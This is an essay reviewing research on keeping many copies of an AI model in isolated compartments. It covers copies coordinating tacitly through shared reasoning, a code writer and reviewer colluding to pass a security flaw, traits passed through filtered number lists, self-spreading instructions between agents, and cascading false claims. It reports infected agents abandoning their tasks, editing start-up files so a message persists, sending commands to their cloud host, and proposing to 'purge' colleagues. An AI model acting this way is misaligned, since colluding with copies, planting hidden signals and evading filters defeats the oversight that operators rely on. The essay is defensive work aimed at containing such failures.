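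One objection is that a copy's cooperation is correlated with its twin's but doesn't cause it. If the twin's choice is already fixed, the copy still gains more by defecting. Hofstadter agreed about the causation. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him denying that he endorses "any mystical kind of causality". The disagreement is over whether a choice should be judged only by what it causes or also by what it reveals. Philosophers have the same argument over Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take a second, smaller prize as well. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it expected the player to leave the smaller prize behind. Fourny (2017) associates taking both prizes with conventional game theory, in which a player's choice is independent of the past. Taking only the closed box fits with superrationality.

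Twins in a prisoner's dilemma will both defect if they reason causally and both cooperate if they reason superrationally. They choose alike in either case, so an operator doesn't need to settle which way of reasoning is correct.

The copies don't have to be exactly alike, either. If the other copy has a chance *q* of making the same choice, a copy that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's expects 3*q* dollars from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperating therefore looks better once *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

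A stronger objection to the argument is that isolated copies don't stay alike. They read different things and work under different instructions, and a copy that has just dealt with a fraud may judge an offer differently from one that has spent the week on spreadsheets. A copy may also not know who is on the other side of the barrier, and a reason to cooperate with a duplicate is not a reason to cooperate with a stranger who will defect. An operator can use both facts by varying instructions between compartments and not telling copies which model the others run.

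Random variation among the copies also helps when a plan needs all of them to cooperate. Suppose a thousand isolated copies each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret. If their choices vary independently, the chance that all thousand keep it is about 0.00004. If they all follow the same reasoning to the same choice, the chance is still 99%. Random variation would barely affect a plan that needs only most of the copies.

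Unspoken agreement is a particular problem when one copy checks another. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* gives the example of a model that writes some code and then, in the same conversation, reviews it for security flaws. The reviewer works from the same internal computations as the writer, so both would have access to any signal in them to let a flaw through. Starting the review from a different opening text would remove the signal, but the writer and reviewer would still share the same inclinations.

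If a barrier closes unexpectedly, copies on both sides can use their similarity to work out what the others would most naturally do, and settle on the same file format or fallback plan. This works when everyone should do the same thing, but Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma requires one person to act differently from the rest. Twenty people who cannot communicate are each offered a billion dollars for sending a telegram, but nobody gets anything if two or more send one. Twenty identical reasoners with no source of randomness will send twenty telegrams or none. If each independently decides at random, with a one in twenty chance of sending a telegram, the chance of exactly one telegram is about 38%.

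Isolated copies constantly run into this problem when they have to divide work. If a hundred copies each pick one of a hundred files at random to inspect, they will cover about 63 of them. They can cover all hundred without exchanging messages if the operator numbers the copies before separating them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A barrier that lets some material through usually relies on someone checking that material. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can influence another in a way that gets past such checks. They named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. The researchers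 then train a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The student often says cats when asked afterwards for its favourite animal. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The effect can be very large, depending on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that loved cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with one training method and 3% of the time with another.

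Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's weights. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change that gave it its bias and ε is the small size of that change. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights by a small step δ. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by

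|δ|² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher whenever the step goes partly in the teacher's direction (δ · Δ > 0).

There is reason to expect that it will. Let *J* be the table of how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes. If the teacher's weights differ from the student's by εΔ, their outputs differ by about ε*J*Δ. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The product of that step with Δ is proportional to |*J*Δ|², which is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's weights. The same argument applies to any task on which the change in the teacher affects its outputs, whether or not the task is about cats.

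The argument assumes a single small step and a teacher whose weights have changed, so it applies only loosely when the bias comes from an instruction. It also requires the models to share a starting point. In a separately trained model, the same weight has a different function, so moving it in the direction Δ has no particular connection with cats.

### How much a shared model matters

Experiments mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. After training with an OLMo teacher that favored cats, a Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

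Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, searched more closely for small effects, using many training runs on small models whose histories they could compare. They counted the runs in which a student ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than every control student. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of such runs and their median rise in the probability of naming the animal. The first four rows are for versions of one model, Pythia.

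| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and a different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

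The effect therefore does not strictly require a shared model, since one student that shared neither starting weights nor data order with its teacher gained 61 points. But it is typically many times larger between copies. Long and Paulo (2026) offer a clue to why in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They changed a model's favourite animal without a teacher, using lists of purely random numbers and leaving selected numbers out of what the model learned from. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different random starts or data orders.

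In one setting that Tang and colleagues tried, models that are not copies of the teacher pick up its preference about as well as copies do. The student in this setting writes the text itself and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities reveal far more than a list of numbers does. An operator who wants to keep compartments separate should not let one train on another's probabilities, whether or not they run the same model.

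The strength of subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues called the effect an artifact of LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves and so takes less computation. They found that the effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues corrected this by tuning the speed of training separately for each add-on size. The smallest add-ons then transferred the most, and penalties that hold a model close to its original state strengthened the effect. Tang and colleagues also got transfer while training all the weights of a small model. The transfer through small add-ons is a problem for anyone running a clan, because giving each compartment its own add-on is an obvious way to teach it specialised skills with little computation.

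### From training data to messages

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, looked for a similar effect in conversation, without any training. They tested all thousand three-digit numbers on Qwen2.5-7B to find those that most increased its preference for a given animal. The number 613, for example, made it favour lions. They then arranged six agents in a chain, each writing to the next, and instructed the first to love such a number and pass its enthusiasm on. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

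Afterwards, the first agent named lions about 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers. The third agent named them five times as often, and the sixth twice as often. The effect was still statistically significant at the sixth agent for three of the ten animals. The team also used a chain of three agents to compare numbers chosen to make the model less truthful with numbers chosen to make it more truthful. The average difference in correct answers was 1.0 percentage points for the first agent and 0.4 for the third.

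These effects are small and come from a contrived set-up, and an agent that keeps praising the number 613 is not hard to spot. But someone reading the messages could not see the connection with lions. In *Mind Viruses*, by contrast, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) spread beliefs between agents by open persuasion, so a reader can see the belief in the messages. Weckbecker and colleagues also note that the link between number and animal is specific to a model. An agent running a different model might come to like 613 without changing its view of lions. It could presumably still pass the number on, so putting a compartment of agents that run a different model between two compartments of copies would not necessarily break the chain.

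### What a check on content can catch

Biases cross between model families in ordinary text. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which answers to everyday requests carried a bias to unrelated models, and none of the defences the team tried could reliably detect it. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found faint traces of the bias in the wording, which people and AI judges could often identify by reading the data. So when unrelated models influence each other, the text usually contains some meaning that a check can find. Copies can also influence each other through lists of numbers that have no meaning. Content checks therefore protect copies less than they protect unrelated models, and an operator who estimates a leak rate from what the filter catches will estimate too low.

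Testing students after training is a partial substitute, but it is easy to do badly. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet kept mentioning the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. Results also depend on the instructions used during the test. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the standard instruction it had trained with, but in 13% with no instruction, not far above the original 9%. A test could miss a trait that appears in daily use if the test conditions are unusual or the tester does not think to look for that trait.

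Limiting the amount of data helps with some training methods. Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights took orders of magnitude more examples than training a small add-on, and that repeating a small set of examples did not substitute for new ones. But when Tang and colleagues trained student models on a teacher's probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

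It is safer to keep one compartment's raw output out of another's training data and to pass on lessons as short statements that a person or a different model has rewritten. This gives up some of the learning that made a large clan attractive. Giving compartments separately pretrained models instead would both weaken the hidden channel and lower the common-cause floor. Fine-tuning one base model differently for each compartment costs much less, but it leaves most of the copies' similarities in place.

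## Experiments on failures that spread among AI agents

The leak rate in the cost model was invented. Experiments on AI agents come closest to measuring the real rate, because researchers can plant a failure in one agent and count how many others pick it up. These experiments can't show how often failures start on their own, because the researchers planted every one.

Early experiments date from 2024. Agent Smith, by Gu and colleagues, used a single manipulated image to set off a self-reinforcing jailbreak (a breach of a model's safety training) across a network of agents that could process images. Lee and Tiwari (2024) demonstrated Prompt Infection, in which a malicious instruction copies itself from agent to agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that such attacks spread through shared memory that stored incoming text and images unchanged. The software copied them, so no agent had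 to accept an idea before passing it on.

### Persuading a team of six

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether an idea could spread by persuasion alone. They put teams of six agents on a shared coding project, with a common workspace, a queue of tasks and private messages, and gave each agent 30 turns. One agent in each team had instructions to promote a belief and could only send messages. All six ran the same model, so each team was a very small clan. At the end, the researchers told the other five to expect a memory wipe and let them write a last note to themselves. An agent counted as infected only if another model judged that its notes clearly promoted the belief.

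Two of the beliefs, about whale welfare and AI welfare, were harmless. The harmful ones were that a particular country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans. The harmless beliefs spread in every model tested, although agents running DeepSeek V3.2 failed to record the one about AI welfare in their notes. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but infected no agents in teams of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. So whether a clan is susceptible to a harmful idea seems to depend heavily on the model its members share.

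Infected Gemini agents stopped their assigned work, wrote manifestos and edited start-up files so that the message would reappear later. More dangerous acts were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent sent commands to the cloud service that hosted it. Infected agents also often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who had not joined, and one told another to isolate a teammate who didn't reply. Barriers can therefore also help an outbreak if infected copies decide whom to cut off.

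In a second layout, the first agent could reach only one colleague, who could reach everyone else. Few agents then took up any of the beliefs, harmless or harmful, because the idea usually stopped at the go-between, though in some trials the go-between passed it on. Of the experiments described here, this is the closest to a compartment with a single gateway. It may overstate how well a gateway works, because the researchers had selected their messages for success in the open layout, where the first agent could reach everyone directly.

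### Ten hops with nothing but files

To see how far an idea could spread, the team next connected agents in pairs. Each agent had its own computer, and the two exchanged messages for ten turns. The researchers then erased the conversation and kept the files. If the second agent's files now contained the idea, they restarted that agent with a new partner and repeated the process, for up to ten hops.

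As with compartments, an outbreak grows only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability *p*, infected agents must average more than 1/*p* meetings each for the outbreak to grow.

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured these chances with messages that told agents to carry out an action and pass the instruction on. The actions ranged from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The last column below is 1/*p*.

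| Agent spreading the instruction | Passed it on | Failed to spread it | Partner did not take it up | Meetings needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% | more than 1.6 |
| Later agent, instruction in its "soul" file | 55% | 23% | 22% | more than 1.8 |
| Later agent, instruction in other files only | 17% | 68% | 14% | more than 5.9 |

The "soul" file holds an agent's personality and standing goals, and its text is added to the model's instructions every time the agent wakes up. About 88% of infected agents had the message in this file. Agents that had stored it only elsewhere often overlooked it at the next session. If an operator stopped agents from editing the soul file, an infected agent would probably need six meetings instead of two to keep an outbreak growing. This restriction would make the message less likely to persist into an agent's later sessions,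 without cutting any links between agents.

The percentages are probably too high for a busy workplace, because most of the agents started with no task and were already connected to a partner. Agents with coding tasks spread the message less, mainly because they became occupied with their project files and forgot about it. Agents with no defined personality or goals were easier to infect than the default agents, and agents that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious of what they read.

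Susceptibility to the action messages also varied by model, but the ranking changed. GPT-5.4 had resisted the belief in AI dominance, yet it was about as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that resists one kind of spreading idea will resist another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune even when the researchers put the message directly into its soul file. It deleted the text and warned its partner.

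### What survives the journey

Beliefs changed as they spread between agents. A message about American dominance became a remark about the agents' dependence on a certain type of processor and operating system. A campaign for AI rights became a custom of treating the next mind one meets as real, and no longer included a position on rights. Agents retold ideas in their own words, often in a more agreeable form, and merged them with their original helpful personality.

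Over ten hops, a diluted idea infected new agents about as often as one that had kept its content. Later generations may therefore do less harm, but an operator who searches for the original doctrine will miss them. Searching for the request to pass something on would be better, because that request survives longer than the reason for it.

Messages that agents copied word for word kept their content much better. They still changed occasionally, and for two of the four action messages, some variants became more infectious than the originals over 20 hops. A slow, unnoticed outbreak could therefore get worse even if no attacker improves the message.

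So far there is little sign of this outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 1.4 million posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found roughly 2,000 that tried to start such a chain. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted in sync wrote most of the messages. A few other agents followed their instructions but stopped soon after the seven did. The team also built a small imitation of the site, where persuasion alone never spread an idea beyond its first host. Agents there trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted whatever the agents repeated. A shared message board may connect compartments broadly, but a given idea will not necessarily spread between them.

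### Ordinary errors

Agents need much less persuasion to accept a false fact than a doctrine. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six widely used software frameworks for running teams of agents. In each framework, they gave one agent instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in teams with reviewers.

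How the error spread depended on how the agents were connected. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In star layouts, where a manager deals with all the workers, it spread to all the workers at once after the manager accepted it. In meshes, where agents broadcast to each other, it reached nearly all of them within three message steps.

Where the error started mattered even more. When it began with the manager of a star-shaped team, it always reached the whole team. When it began with a worker, the manager was the best barrier to its spread, and the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

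The way a false claim was presented also had a large effect. A claim sent as an ordinary message seldom reached the finished work, but the same claim presented as company policy did in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. In a clan, mistakes with that kind of authority would often come from the copies that direct others.

Xie and colleagues fitted these results with a model much like those used for epidemics. In each round, an affected agent passes the error along each of its outgoing links with probability β, and drops the error itself with probability δ. While few agents are affected, the error grows if

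βρ > δ

where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how much messages can circulate and multiply. It is 5 for six agents who all write to each other, and 0 for a chain in which messages only move forward.

| Layout | β | δ | Share of agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with some sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
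| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The δ column shows that an agent that had accepted the error dropped it in at most one round in 40, so a team can't be relied on to correct itself. Waiting also made corrections harder. In one test, a correction at the second step came after an average of one round of contaminated work, and one at the sixth step came after 3.9 rounds.

The formula also shows why removing a few links within a team does little. Any network in which a message can return to its sender has a ρ of at least 1. With the mesh's values of β and δ, growth stops only when ρ falls below 0.07, so the operator would have to remove every loop. Six fully connected agents could keep all their links if β fell from 0.37 to below 0.005, which would take a very effective check on what each agent accepts.

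Even with every loop removed, an error can pass down a forward chain to the last agent, though it doesn't multiply because ρ is 0. Links may also grow stronger as they become fewer. β was 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh, perhaps because an agent with one source has nothing to compare it with, but the frameworks differed in other ways too, so this is only a suggestion. Unlike thinning the links, complete separation prevents an error from spreading between compartments because it leaves no path.

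Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, reports reproduction numbers for false claims among six agents that answered factual questions over five rounds. Under attack, the number was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring (with an average cascade of 2.1 agents), 1.13 when all of them were connected (4.8 agents), and 1.21 in a network with hubs (5.6 agents). These numbers are sums of estimated adoption probabilities, not counts of actual cases. The paper's tables also give two different values without an attack, 0.34 and 0.04, so the ranking of layouts is more believable than the figures.

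Six agents are also too few to show what happens above the threshold. A cascade that reaches 5.6 of the six agents leaves almost none to infect, so an outbreak that would stop at 20 agents looks much like one that would spread through a clan of a million.

### When a small minority changes everyone's habits

Some failures need more than one source to spread. A clan might settle on a bad convention, such as a sloppy way of marking work as finished, because each copy goes along with what most others do. Passaro, Flint and colleagues studied conventions in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, 2026). When two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings.

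The agents in these simulations followed tables of probabilities instead of running a language model. An earlier study had extracted the tables from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, which date from 2024 and early 2025. All members of a population used the same table, so they were copies that differed only in their memories and their neighbours. Current models may behave quite differently, but none of the experiments with live agents described here came close to this scale.

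Populations with sparse networks usually took longer to agree. With QwQ-32B, populations whose agents had four neighbours each took between 1.3 and 12 times as long to settle as those where any agent could meet any other. Sixteen neighbours each were enough to remove most of the delay, and no population with that many took more than 1.8 times as long. In a few cases the sparse network did better. For one pair of words, Llama agents never agreed when they mixed freely but always did with four fixed neighbours.

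Passaro and colleagues then let 10,000 agents settle on one of two words and replaced some of them with committed agents that always used the other. The table shows the median, across models and word pairs, of the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

| Where the committed agents sat | Network with large hubs | Network with nearly equal members |
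|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% | 6% |
| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% | 15% |

In the network with large hubs, producing the same effect took about six times as many agents at random positions as at the hubs. No agent had to break a rule or send a false message, so a content filter would have flagged nothing.

Results varied widely around the medians. Some conventions among Llama agents were overturned by between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000, and some collapsed with none. Others held until nearly every agent was committed to the alternative.

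Committed minorities mostly found it easier to overturn a population's naturally preferred word in sparse populations than in fully mixed ones. Among Phi-4 agents, the minority needed was 29% when everyone could meet, but only 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For GPT-4o, it fell from 17% to 12%. It hardly changed for QwQ-32B, and for Llama it rose from 24% to 31%. A likely reason for the usual drop is that committed agents cluster by chance around some of the others. If 13% of agents are committed and each agent has four neighbours, about one agent in twelve has at least two committed neighbours and so hears the new word at least half the time. In a fully mixed population, no agent hears it in much more than 13% of meetings over the long run.

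A single stubborn member can have a similar effect on a small group. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that conversations between AI agents closely follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for human opinions. In a simple version, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its own starting belief, with weight γ, and the current opinions of the others, with weight 1 − γ. Suppose one of *N* agents never moves from an opinion of 1, and all the others start at 0 and listen to everyone equally. They settle at

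(1 − γ)/(1 + γ(*N* − 2))

If the other agents give no weight to their initial opinions (γ = 0), they all end up agreeing with the stubborn agent, however large the group is. If γ is 0.1, they move 64% of the way toward the stubborn agent's opinion in a group of six and 8% in a group of 100. Abedini and colleagues therefore list adding honest agents as one form of protection, although running them costs money.

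Smaller compartments limit the number of victims when one contact is enough to pass a failure on, but they are also easier to take over when a failure needs a certain share of the copies to spread. At the 29% that Phi-4 needed in a mixed population, 29 corrupted copies could take over a compartment of 100 if they all got into it, but would be far too few to take over a mixed clan of 10,000. In practice, fewer than 29 might be enough for the compartment, since chance has a larger effect in small groups.

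The damage would still stop at the compartment's edge, so small compartments remain sensible where the operator can tolerate losing one. An operator can also make capture easier to notice by having an auditor with read-only access compare conventions across compartments. Passaro and colleagues' networks were random and had no compartments, so their results don't show how readily a captured group would tip its neighbours.

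### Links, hubs and warnings

An operator with a limited budget should probably protect the hubs first. Failures that started at the hub did the most damage in Xie and colleagues' star-shaped networks, and hubs were the easiest place to overturn a convention in Passaro and colleagues' networks. A manager that runs a different model from its workers, or that checks claims before repeating them, could stop many errors without removing any links. Shared services need the same care, even if nobody thinks of them as members of the network. Of the three attacks that Jamshidi tried, corrupting the fact-checker that served all six agents produced the most false claims.

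In Jamshidi's tests, isolating unreliable agents was the least effective of three defences against false claims. With no defence, 11.8% of claims were false. Isolating unreliable agents reduced this to 10.4%, giving them less weight to 9.7%, and checking claims against outside evidence to 8.9%. All three together reduced it to 7.2%.

When a stricter rule excluded an average of 1.9 of the six agents instead of 1.2, false claims fell further, to 6.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.1%. The stricter rule had excluded some agents whose contributions were still useful on balance.

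Checking messages leaves the network intact. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It sends contradictions back to the message's author and can look up claims missing from the record. The layer prevented the final infection in at least 89% of runs. To save effort, one setting looks up missing claims only when they come from hubs.

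The easiest measure was a one-paragraph warning added to an agent's instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues used it to explain that self-spreading ideas exist and to tell the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. The action messages then stopped spreading altogether. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to remove the message from its files.

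The team tried to defeat the warning by testing more than 150 new messages on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond one hop, and the best infected a first partner only about 5% of the time. The defence had an advantage because these messages died out unless they included an explicit request to be passed on, which is exactly what the warning described.

For the same reason, the warning addresses only part of the problem. Xie and colleagues' outdated notice contained no request to pass it on, so an agent watching for self-spreading ideas would have had no reason to doubt it. The warning would be equally useless against the subliminal effects that Weckbecker and colleagues found, in which the messages have no visible link to the trait they transmit. It also relies on the judgement of copies that all think alike, so a message that gets past one warned copy will probably get past the rest.

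A barrier in the software holds whether or not the copy behind it has been fooled. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of defences, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest that divided memory and separate privileges may last longer than filters on prompts. Making agents more resistant to their peers in general is a poor substitute for either, because it also makes it harder for them to agree. Abedini and colleagues propose that agents listen to each other by default and reduce their trust in members that behave like attackers.

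An operator can also combine warnings with barriers between compartments. The leak rate is roughly the number of meetings an affected copy has with copies in other compartments, multiplied by the chance that a meeting passes on the failure. In the paired experiments that chance was about one half, so keeping the leak rate at 0.001 would allow only one outside meeting for every 500 affected copies. If a warning cut the chance to 5%, the operator could allow one meeting for every 50 affected copies at the same leak rate, or keep the old limit and lower the leak rate to 0.0001. Keeping the old limit is safer while nobody knows which messages the warning will fail to stop.

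## Experiments on what groups lose when members are kept apart

Limiting meetings between compartments blocks useful lessons along with failures. Research on groups only partly supports the cost model's assumption that every doubling of a compartment makes its members more productive. Groups whose members can all see each other's work spread good answers fastest, but they also tend to agree early, and a partly divided group sometimes ends up with a better answer.

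### Fast spreading and early agreement

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated 100 agents working on the same problem. The parts of the problem interacted, so a change that improved one solution could make another worse. In each round, an agent copied the best solution among its contacts if that solution was better than its own. Otherwise, it tried a small change to its own solution and kept the change if it helped.

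When every agent could see every other, the group improved quickly and then got stuck, because everyone had copied the same decent solution and no small change could improve it. When the agents were arranged in a line and each saw only its immediate neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, so the agents kept exploring different solutions for longer and the group eventually did better. The fully connected group is therefore the better choice only when the deadline is tight.

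Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, looked for a compromise by dividing a simulated organisation into groups of seven, with each member linked to the other six, and then replacing some of these links with random ones to other groups. Members held beliefs about 100 facts, grouped in blocks of five, and a block earned points only if all five beliefs were right. Members tended to adopt the majority view among contacts with higher scores than their own.

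The organisation did best in the long run when about 10% of links crossed between groups. More cross-group links made learning faster but lowered the final score. The average score was 36.7 out of 100 when everyone was linked to everyone else, and close to zero when the groups were completely isolated. The 2010 version of the paper, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, also favours moderate linking.

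Isolation did so badly because an isolated group lacks most of the pieces of a good answer. Each belief starts with a one in three chance of being right, so a member has a given block right with a probability of 1 in 243. The chance that at least one member does is about 3% in a group of seven and 68% in an organisation of 280, the smaller of the two sizes given in the draft. A fully connected organisation therefore has many of the pieces, but its members copy the early leaders before combining the pieces, and nobody in the model can rediscover a belief that has died out.

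The best amount of contact for learning may be too much for containing failures. With 10% of links crossing between groups, each group of seven has about four links to other groups. In the experiments on pairs of AI agents, an instruction spread in about half of meetings. At that rate, an affected group would pass the failure to two others on average, and the outbreak would grow. The compartment reproduction number would stay below 1 only if each link passed on the failure less than 24% of the time. An operator who wants this much contact needs checks between groups that stop most failures and let most lessons through.

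Early agreement can also result from bad luck. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know that. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from their contacts' results as well as their own. In a fully connected group, where everyone sees all the results, a run of unlucky ones can convince everyone to drop the new method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. On a ring, where each scientist sees only two others' results, somebody is more likely to keep using the new method. Rings took longer to agree than fully connected groups but more often settled on the better method.

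Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) varied the settings of the same model and found this advantage mainly on hard problems, where the methods are nearly equal, there are few scientists and each round produces little data. On easier problems, more contact saved time with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Human groups searching for oil and medicines

Experiments with people have supported both sides. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, had groups of 16 people search a map for oil in an online game of 15 rounds. The map had one high peak among many lower ones, the kind of problem on which slow networks were supposed to do better. In every round, each player saw where three others had drilled and what they had earned. That number was the same in all eight networks, which differed in how many steps a discovery needed to reach the whole group.

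The groups with short paths did better. Connected groups also did better on average than equal numbers of people searching alone, because knowledge of good locations could spread. Mason and Watts attributed the difference between their results and earlier simulations to how people decide when to explore. Simulated agents follow a fixed rule about copying, whereas the players' willingness to explore depended partly on their network.

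Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, got the opposite result. Their participants combined ingredients into virtual medicines. More than one line of development was promising, and the best medicines required products from different lines. People in fully connected groups copied whoever was most successful, and the groups soon lost most of their variety. Partly connected groups of the same size continued to develop more lines and eventually produced complex medicines that no fully connected group made.

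Separation is more useful when a good answer has to combine partial results that look mediocre by themselves. In the drilling task, a player who copies a good site gets its full value, so the group loses little by abandoning other sites. In the medicine task, an abandoned line of medicines may contain an ingredient that the best medicine needs.

How quickly the group can check an answer also matters. If a copy finds a software bug and a test confirms the repair, there is little reason to keep the repair from other compartments. If the evidence for a new method is noisy, as in Zollman's model, it may be better to let two compartments test it separately before they compare results. An operator could also keep compartments apart early in a project and connect them later, though neither experiment shows when to switch.

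### What changes when the members start alike

Separation helped these groups mainly by preserving differences, and copies have fewer differences to preserve. If everyone in Fang and colleagues' model started with identical beliefs, no member would see a better performer to learn from, so the organisation would keep its starting score, which averages about 0.4 out of 100, whatever its network. Real copies are less limited, because they try new things and chance leads them to try somewhat different ones. Still, an operator who divides a clan into ten compartments will probably get fewer than ten independent lines of search.

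Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike copies can be. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive they liked, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which is a program that renders images by following rays of light, or a self-hosting compiler. The agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

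The benefit in Zollman's model should carry over better. The danger in that model comes from unlucky data, and two compartments that run their own tests get different data even if they reason identically. Suppose a useful method has a 10% chance of looking bad in a first trial. If all copies rely on one trial, the chance that they all drop the method is 10%, but if two compartments rely on separate trials, the chance that both drop it is 1%. This only works if the compartments generate their own evidence, because two compartments that read the same misleading report will probably both believe it.

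In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured how sharing information affects copies. Sixteen agents, all running the same model, each had a job to submit to one of two servers. In each round, server A could process six jobs and server B two. In one test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 first chose A. The ten whose jobs A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B then rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. Without the shared counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

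In another test, seeing the same counts helped. Server A had failed and recovered, but its delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. Groups of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of their deadlines when they could see the counts and 74% when they couldn't, because the counts could show that a job had gone through at A. Withholding the counts, which had avoided crowding in the first test, now hid the discovery that A was working again.

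Even a correct discovery led to crowding once everyone knew about it. In a later test, nine agents still had jobs to submit, and the two servers, A and B, could have completed eight of them. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents knew that A could recover and saw a record of a successful request there, all nine chose A in all 24 runs. A completed six jobs and B received none.

Ezaki and colleagues reduced the crowding without separating the agents, by giving each one a number and no instructions for using it. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread their requests better and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number. The overall share of agents that chose each server hardly changed. When copies need variety to divide up work, different inputs may therefore provide it with fewer drawbacks than barriers. They probably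 help less in a search for new ideas, since the numbers contain no information about the problem.

### Do AI agents do better when they can talk?

Anthropic compared the two arrangements by having agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Forty-five instances of Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

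The agents with the forum found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents. But about half of their finds were outside the core code that the independent agents were told to search, and within that code the two methods were about equally productive. Being free to search elsewhere may therefore explain much of the difference. The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, and the independent agents found nine that the agents with the forum missed despite their much larger effort. The agents with the forum also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this to beat uncoordinated search in future.

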